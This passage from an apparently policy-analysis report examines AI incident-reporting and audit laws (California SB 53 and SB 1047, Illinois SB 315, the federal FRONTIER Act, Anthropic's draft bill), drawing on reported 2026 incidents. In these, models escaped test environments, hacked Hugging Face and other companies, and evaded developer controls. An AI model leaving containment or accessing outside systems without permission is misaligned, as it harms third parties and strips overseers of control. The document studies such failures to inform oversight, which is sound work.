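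*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July and says Hugging Face shut the models out two days later, before it knew whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own models. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed the unusual activity, but its statement does not say when.

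### The missing element

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The intrusion partly met the definitions of three but did not fully meet any of the four.

| Kind of incident | What the intrusion had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Nothing that either company reported | Interference with a frontier model's weights, and a casualty |
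| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control | A casualty |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Subverted controls and, arguably, increased risk | Deception of OpenAI |

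The definition based on loss of control comes closest to covering the intrusion. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is a clear example in the ordinary sense of the term. The intrusion fell outside the definition only because no one was killed or injured. If it had disabled a hospital's computers and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days.

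Damage to property can satisfy only the definition based on catastrophic risk. The intrusion matched two kinds of conduct listed in the law, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But on the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk "materialises" when the harm reaches the law's thresholds, and the exposure of some datasets and credentials almost certainly did not cost $1 billion.

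The deception definition was the most likely to apply to a near miss, because deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's models got around the company's controls, but its statement describes no attempt to mislead its staff. Posing as an authorised user of Hugging Face is arguably deceptive, but the definition covers only deception of the model's own developer. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not have helped OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking.

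The state's finding therefore follows the text of SB 53 but fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The preamble, in AGORA's copy, says that reporting lets the government respond when frontier models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. A model that can break into another company's systems unaided has such a capability whether or not it injures anyone. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office listed "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" among the reportable incidents without mentioning injury.

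According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments added part of the injury requirement by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits SB 53's whistleblower protections, because a company could argue that an engineer who keeps models inside their test environments does not work on such incidents.

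### Whether SB 1047 would have done better

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty.

The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a report if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. The intrusion fits two of them, because a model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, and the developer's technical controls failed critically. OpenAI's staff had asked the models for solutions to test problems, not for an attack on Hugging Face, which would have weakened any claim that they had requested the hacking. The failure of the isolated environment would have been even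 harder to explain away.

The argument would have been over the word "increases". OpenAI could have said that the intrusion revealed an ability its models already had, and so did not increase the risk of a critical harm. But models with relaxed safeguards are more dangerous on the open internet than in a sealed environment, so the risk rose when they got out and stayed higher until someone stopped them. A court might still have asked for evidence that the extra risk included mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

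If the definition applied, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. Even if OpenAI had established the facts only on the day of its announcement, its report would have been due by 24 July. By then the public knew about the intrusion, so a report would have added little unless it contained unpublished details.

Wiener's case is weaker if he means that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. The bill would have prohibited a developer from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The attorney general could have argued that a hacking test with flawed containment was not reasonable, but only after learning of the flaw. OpenAI would also have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a yearly audit. An auditor might have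 criticised how OpenAI isolated its tests, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

### What came to light without a legal duty

Several other incidents became public between July and September. One preceded OpenAI's announcement by a day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Mission Local mentions another, which Reuters had uncovered. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), written for the Associated Press, lists most of the rest.

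| Made public | Developer | What happened | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | An unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI described it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI identified its models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations during tests | Anthropic reviewed its old tests and published the result |
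| 5 August | Meta | A model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company | Meta disclosed it |
| Early September | OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test | Google confirmed it after questions from the Wall Street Journal |
| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it |
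| 25 September | OpenAI | Agents used US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI disclosed it |

CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers further disclosures that OpenAI made in September. SB 53 required none of these disclosures. Companies volunteered the news in half of the eight cases in the table, and in the others a victim, a journalist or a government made it public first. Some of the delays were long. The Australian public learned of the June intrusion 98 days after it happened, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure about US government websites, the research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had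 also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

Incident reporting depends heavily on whether a company reviews its records. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed only by going back through more than 141,000 test runs. For a company that never did such a review, SB 53's reporting period would never have started, and SB 1047's clause on suspected incidents would have helped only if there had been warning signs.

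Irregular, a security start-up hired by three of the developers, was running the tests in which the models of Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real companies. Irregular said the Meta episode involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Incident reports are supposed to solve this kind of problem, since every other customer can learn of a fault from one developer's report. If someone had noticed Google's incidents in May and reported them to an office that passed on warnings, other developers could have checked their own tests months earlier. SB 53 puts no reporting duty on a contractor like Irregular.

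SB 1047 might not have covered all of these incidents either. In one of Google's cases, the model got in by guessing passwords, and it is hard to argue that this demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster costing $500 million.

OpenAI's strongest response was also voluntary. On 26 September, the day after it disclosed its agents' visits to US government websites, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. SB 53 gave no California official the power to order either step, and OpenAI could decide for itself when it had done enough to resume training.

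### Newsom's order to state agencies

A spokesperson for Newsom, who had signed SB 53, defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

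Newsom's recommendations later in the autumn suggest which parts. Independent testing resembles SB 1047's yearly audit, the verified containment protocols its safety protocol, and the emergency shutdown power its shutdown duty. The recommendations go further in two ways. An independent tester examines the model itself, whereas SB 1047's auditor would have examined the developer's compliance. SB 1047 would also have let the developer decide when to shut a model down, unless a court ordered it to.

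A governor can direct agencies to prepare plans, but only the legislature can change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Until it does, a developer whose model repeats the Hugging Face intrusion will have no duty under that law to report it.

### Survivable failures or missed warnings

The incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI failures will be partial and that people will notice and correct them. None caused a reported casualty. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls, locked away the prototype, and brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company also asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".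 California's attorney general sued OpenAI without relying on SB 53.

In its account, Hugging Face also advised other companies to have an open-weight model ready before an attack, a subject no regulator had asked about. When its staff tried to analyse this attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. A confidential report to a state office would not have spread the advice to other companies.

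This is good evidence that some dangerous failures happen early and are survivable. It is weaker evidence that the next ones will be, because people can only study incidents they survived. The harm was also limited partly because the models were looking for the answers to a test. The results would have been different if models had used similar abilities to pursue a goal that required damaging a power grid. The record also does not yet show that the response worked, because the incidents with known dates happened between May and July, mostly before anyone had announced a change. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

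The opposing reading is that a law triggered by injury misses the events that most need recording. This is hard to deny for SB 53. The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents could omit every event in the table above, leaving legislators with an official record that contains nothing about the most informative year so far.

Both readings can be right, because one is about how AI fails and the other about whether the state finds out. But the response that supports the optimistic reading depended on publicity, and none of that publicity came from the reporting duty. The optimists' case for leaving disclosure to companies depends on companies continuing to volunteer bad news, which they may be less willing to do now that OpenAI is being sued over an incident it helped to explain.

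### The case for a high threshold

There are reasons not to require a report of everything that goes wrong. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. But AI models breaking into other companies has been a demonstrated risk since July 2026, so the same principle favours adding it to the law.

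A low threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and the Carnegie report lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that California has to make early. The risk is much greater when the trigger is vague than when it names a specific event. Anthropic's review found three break-ins in more than 141,000 test runs, so a duty to report break-ins would have produced three reports. If the law instead covered any behaviour that a reviewer found worrying, and one run in a thousand contained some, the same review would have produced about 141 reports.

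A more serious concern is that reports could leak. A report about a model that escaped may describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed, and a state office that collects such reports becomes an attractive target for hackers. SB 53 already keeps reports confidential and requires officials to consider security before they share them. It also requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the model was in internal use, all of which a developer can provide without explaining how the model got out.

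Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. American corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so they can't refuse to report on that ground, but a developer that expects a penalty for each incident it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly than Anthropic did. A lower reporting threshold gives it more to fear. American aviation addresses this problem by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collect confidential safety reports. The Federal Aviation Administration also usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. California could similarly bar the state from using a near-miss report to seek a penalty, while still letting victims sue over the event itself.

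A low threshold can also be clear. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classed the breach as an incident because it directly harmed property and a company's assets, without requiring an injury. California could require a brief notice whenever a developer's model leaves its test environment or enters an outsider's systems without permission, and keep the fuller duties for events that hurt people. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and the break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google. It would not have covered OpenAI's agents reading public data on US government websites, which is probably right.

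## Outside audits and the power to stop a release: New York, Illinois and Congress

California's SB 53 makes developers publish safety frameworks but doesn't require an outsider to check whether developers follow them. Illinois will add that check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Two proposals in Congress would also have outsiders assess how dangerous the models are, and would give the federal government a way to stop a release.

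### How New York and Illinois depart from California

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three states' laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

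| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
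| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The higher penalties change little, because a developer that weighed only the fines would still need to expect 68 violations in Illinois, compared with 200 in California, to justify the $200 million precaution in the earlier example. In all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) points out, so victims cannot sue under it.

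The Illinois time limit for reporting an incident starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so Illinois gives a company less room to delay reporting while it confirms a suspicion.

Neither New York's nor Illinois's incident rules would cover most near misses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts stolen weights or loss of control only if they cause death or injury. New York's amended law is based on the same template.

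### What an auditor checks

The audit duty in Illinois begins on 1 January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MultiState, this leaves roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to train auditors and work out methods.

Under the amendment, the auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents published with redactions. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviation, and recommends improvements. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have the authority to carry it out.

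Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the amendment lets the developer redact that version too, so the state depends partly on the company's judgement about what to withhold.

An audit of this kind tests only whether a company kept its promises, not whether they were good enough. If a framework commits the developer to a trial in which 20 novice volunteers try to plan a biological attack with the model's help, an auditor can confirm that the company recruited them, ran the trial and showed the result to the right executive. But even if all 20 fail, the true success rate among novices could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone judging the model's safety would have to object that the trial was too small, but a compliance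 auditor has no duty to do so.

Compliance audits are still worth having, partly because they are feasible now. An auditor can compare a company's records with its framework without waiting for scientists to agree on a test of safety. Audits would also have helped when OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the company's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. An outside auditor would have had to read the relevant passage, form a view and sign a report.

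However, audits also make firm promises riskier for developers. If the chance that the state learns of a broken commitment rises from 10% to 90%, a developer has nine times as much reason both to keep the commitment and to leave it out of the next version of its framework. SB 315 requires a framework to cover ten subjects but, like SB 53, mostly lets the developer decide how much to promise on each. Audits work better when someone other than the developer sets a minimum for those promises.

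### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules stop a company from directly paying for a favourable report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. An auditor that earns $5 million a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for ten years would risk $45 million in later fees if its first report angered the client. Bond issuers also choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

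*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would reduce this dependence. The government would do most of the checking itself, and would accredit and supervise private verifiers. Developers could choose some of those verifiers, but in the plan's final phase the government would also assign one for each kind of risk. A verifier assigned by the government has less reason to please the developer. The plan requires the government to have enough expertise to examine frontier models, which is demanding, but licensing requires it too.

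### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress combines compliance audits with safety assessments. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

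Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It has six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier's duties come on top of those below it.

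| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
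| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The middle tier includes many companies that SB 53's revenue threshold leaves out, because $50 million over three years is far less than $500 million in one. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework and no audit. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

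An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and review them every year. A developer could then no longer pass an audit by promising almost nothing, which is the main weakness of auditing a company against its own promises. How much this helped would depend on how demanding the requirements were.

Each day of a continuing violation would also count separately, with a fine of up to $1 million a day. A breach that lasted 200 days could therefore bring $200 million in fines, as much as the precaution in the earlier example would cost. SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum but no rule that counts each day separately.

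### Near misses under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury condition from two of them, so a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. As in Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period would start when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred.

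OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under this rule. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", which, read broadly, might include a coding agent deleting the wrong folder. The Under Secretary could make rules about what the reports must contain, but defining the term would do more to keep out trivial reports.

The reports would go to the Commerce Department in confidence. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, so several offices could notice a pattern. As in California, the public would get only anonymised totals, and the bill would not require officials to warn other developers about a shared fault.

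### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body that assesses whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards are good enough. The verifier, not the model, would need a federal licence. To get one, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods that the Under Secretary finds adequate.

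The assessment then follows a fixed timetable:

1. The developer gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
4. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
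5. The developer sends the government its own report, including the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

If a new capability or other information makes an earlier favourable finding wrong, the verifier must send a further report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. Assessments also cover models the company uses only internally.

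A verifier can lose its licence if models it has assessed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe, except when someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Few verifiers could pay the damages from a catastrophe, and without some protection few firms might take the work. But the immunity removes the threat of damages for careless assessments, so nearly all the pressure to be accurate would come from the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

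That might be difficult in practice. Only a handful of companies would qualify as very large developers, so there would be few clients and probably few verifiers. If an official revoked one of three licences, the remaining two verifiers would have more work than they could do. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the market has enough capacity and independence.

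### How much risk is acceptable

The verifier must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is an advance, because few other proposals state any standard of acceptable risk, but the standard is weaker than the one in Shavell's model.

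The bill compares total benefits with total risk, so a model can pass without worthwhile precautions. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the model passes easily, even if the developer has skipped the earlier example's $200 million precaution, which would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. By Shavell's reasoning, the developer should take that precaution however large the total benefits are.

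The test also gives developers a reason to forecast enormous benefits. A company that persuades its verifier that a model will bring $1 trillion in medical advances could justify a 50% chance of the same catastrophe. Congress could fix both problems by having the verifier judge instead whether the developer has taken every precaution whose benefit to society exceeds its cost. The verifier would still have to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure well, but it could often compare two levels of safety more confidently than estimate the total risk.

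A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release either. The bill does not require developers to wait for an assessment before releasing a model, so a developer that releases a new model every few weeks could release several between reports. The developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill's text does not require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary would, however, have to make rules about when corrective action is mandatory.

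### An emergency order from the Commerce Department

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally warn the developer beforehand and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too close. Within ten days the developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more days to decide the matter and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings. Anyone who violated an order would face fines of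 up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by adjusting the model slightly and renaming it. Like the withdrawal of a licence, an order could not stop people from using copies of the weights they had already downloaded.

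The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This could mean that only the risk has to be present, even if the harm is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could act against almost any model with a serious dangerous capability. A court might read the definition more narrowly because Congress called the orders emergency orders. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

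### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a different way to stop a dangerous model. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it turned the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had promoted since June, into legal text, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

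Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to notify the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it found such a risk in the second week of a three-month assessment, it would apparently have no deadline until the assessment ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion.

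Even after the notice, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block the model and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question itself, "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It could block the model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

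| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models? | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that certify themselves and register |
| Who can tighten the standards? | The Under Secretary, by regulation | Congress |
| Who decides to stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| When does a court hear the case? | After a final order, usually weeks after the model stops | Before the model stops |
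| How much weight does the government's view carry? | It stands unless arbitrary or unlawful | None automatically |

The casualty and damage figures match SB 53's, but California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the state may intervene. The draft also adds the word "imminent", which makes the condition much harder to prove. If a model can teach a novice to make a pathogen, an attack might still be months away, and the developer could argue that the danger is serious but not imminent. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had already asked that enforcement before harm occurs be limited mainly to imminent catastrophic risks.

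### What the critics object to

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. He accepts that the draft has better provisions on company security, failures of containment and AI that automates AI research. But he thinks strong rules have become more politically feasible since the incidents of summer 2026, which makes a weaker bill harder to excuse.

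One objection is that the evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. This competition would serve the companies being audited, because they are the customers, and the people who benefit from a strict audit have no part in choosing it. Registration without standards would also make it hard for the public to tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one.

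Nathan Calvin of Encode objected to how the draft balances harms. Under the draft, the court must consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but it is not told to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would still give that danger some weight, since the government has to prove it to get an order. But in a close case, a judge who had found the risk proven but uncertain would have a list of reasons to refuse an order and no equivalent list of reasons to grant one. Adding a single clause on the harm of not acting would solve this.

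Leaving the decision to a court also affects how quickly the government can act. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when they have to. But officials would need enough evidence to persuade a judge who has no technical training and owes them no deference, and they would have to get it from a company that wants to release its model. If the developer published the weights before the court ruled, winning the case would achieve very little.

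### The case for making the government go to court

Anthropic has recent reason to distrust executive power over models. According to a timeline in the Miami Herald (2026), the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the next day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs on AI Models* (2026), they were its most advanced models at the time. Three months earlier, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon for labelling it a threat to national security.

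An official who can suspend a product without going to court can use safety as a pretext to punish a company that has criticised the government or to help its competitors. Companies might then avoid disagreeing publicly with the administration, which would also harm safety, because officials need to hear when their own plans are dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that any attempt to restrict a model should come with mandatory disclosures, court review and possibly a power for Congress to override the restriction.

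The FRONTIER Act responds to part of this concern. It would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the rule covers only restrictions based on that risk, so a future order like the one in June, which concerned foreign access and national security, might fall outside it. Anthropic's draft is broader because it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

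The two bills risk different mistakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken order could keep a harmless model off the market for 45 days before any court could hear an ordinary challenge, which is longer than some models remain the best available. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could stay in use while the government prepared its case. A company can recover from lost sales more easily than a country can recover from an epidemic, so leaving a dangerous model in use is the worse mistake when the harm is irreversible.

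That favours letting the government act first, but not for 45 days without a judge's approval. Congress could allow a suspension of a week or two that would lapse unless a court confirmed it after weighing the harm on both sides. Officials could still stop an open release in time, and a company facing a political attack would soon get an independent hearing.

### What happens to the state laws

Both federal proposals would preempt, or override, state laws on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Hashim expects both proposals to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The June discussion draft proposed preemption for three years, but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

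Supporters of preemption usually argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for the same model. So far the burden is modest, because the three states have adopted nearly identical laws, and Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law that is at least as strict and requires similar audits. Differences between states can also be useful. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" for trying out several approaches to AI legislation. Illinois could not have required the first audits if Congress had displaced state laws in 2025.

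Preemption is easier to justify when the federal law is stronger than the laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act would improve on SB 53 in most respects, particularly in its audits and its treatment of near misses. State attorneys general could also enforce its reporting and audit rules if they opted in. But its honesty rules would be weaker. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill penalises developers for false statements only in their reports on new models, their registration statements, and the reports that very large developers send the government after an assessment, so an executive could mislead the public in an interview without violating it.

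The FRONTIER Act lets states enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, along with laws protecting children and rules on how businesses and individuals use AI. California could therefore probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. Anthropic's draft also preserves child-safety and civil-rights laws, but Hashim reads it as barring state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

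Federal preemption of state safety rules is more dangerous when the federal rules are rigid. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a law which displaces state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, if evaluators turned out to be too lenient, neither the Commerce Department nor the states could raise the standard. Congress could let officials rewrite standards but require public consultation and court review, as it does for most federal regulation. Those requirements would limit officials' ability to misuse the power, which supporters of the draft might worry about.

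### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what they would look like. He said it did not include everything the company wants in law. Some of the company's ideas, including those in a recent essay by chief executive Dario Amodei on pacing AI development, were too new for it to know whether it could turn them into policy. Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

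Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, is not satisfied. He accepts that nobody circulates a bill containing everything they want, but thinks a draft shows what a company is prepared to settle for and that later bargaining tends to start from it. His concern is reasonable because preemption would take effect at once, while the further proposals might never pass.

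Anthropic said in June that state rules should remain in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework, according to Quartz (2026). A federal bill could meet that condition and still protect the public less in some respects than Illinois law does, because the condition compares the bill with Anthropic's proposal and not with the state laws the bill would displace.

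### Voluntary audits before the statutory ones

The first outside audits may come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House later said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

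If the companies keep to these dates, their auditors will be in place a year before Illinois requires any. They will also be in place before the standards are, so at first they may have little to measure the companies against except the companies' own frameworks. A company that misses the deadline will break a promise to the White House but will not face a civil penalty. From January 2028, companies covered by SB 315 will still need an audit that meets its terms, because a voluntary accord cannot displace state law.

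## The EU AI Act: duties before and after a model reaches the market

The European Union already has much of what the FRONTIER Act would create in the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, test those models itself and take them off the European market. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. Developers still don't need permission to release a model.

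The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has one set of rules for AI systems sold for sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, which companies can build into almost any product. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model, the company is responsible for the tool and the developer is responsible for the model. The rules for systems depend on how they are used, the approach Newsom wanted when he vetoed SB 1047, while the strictest rules for models depend on how capable a model is.

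### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

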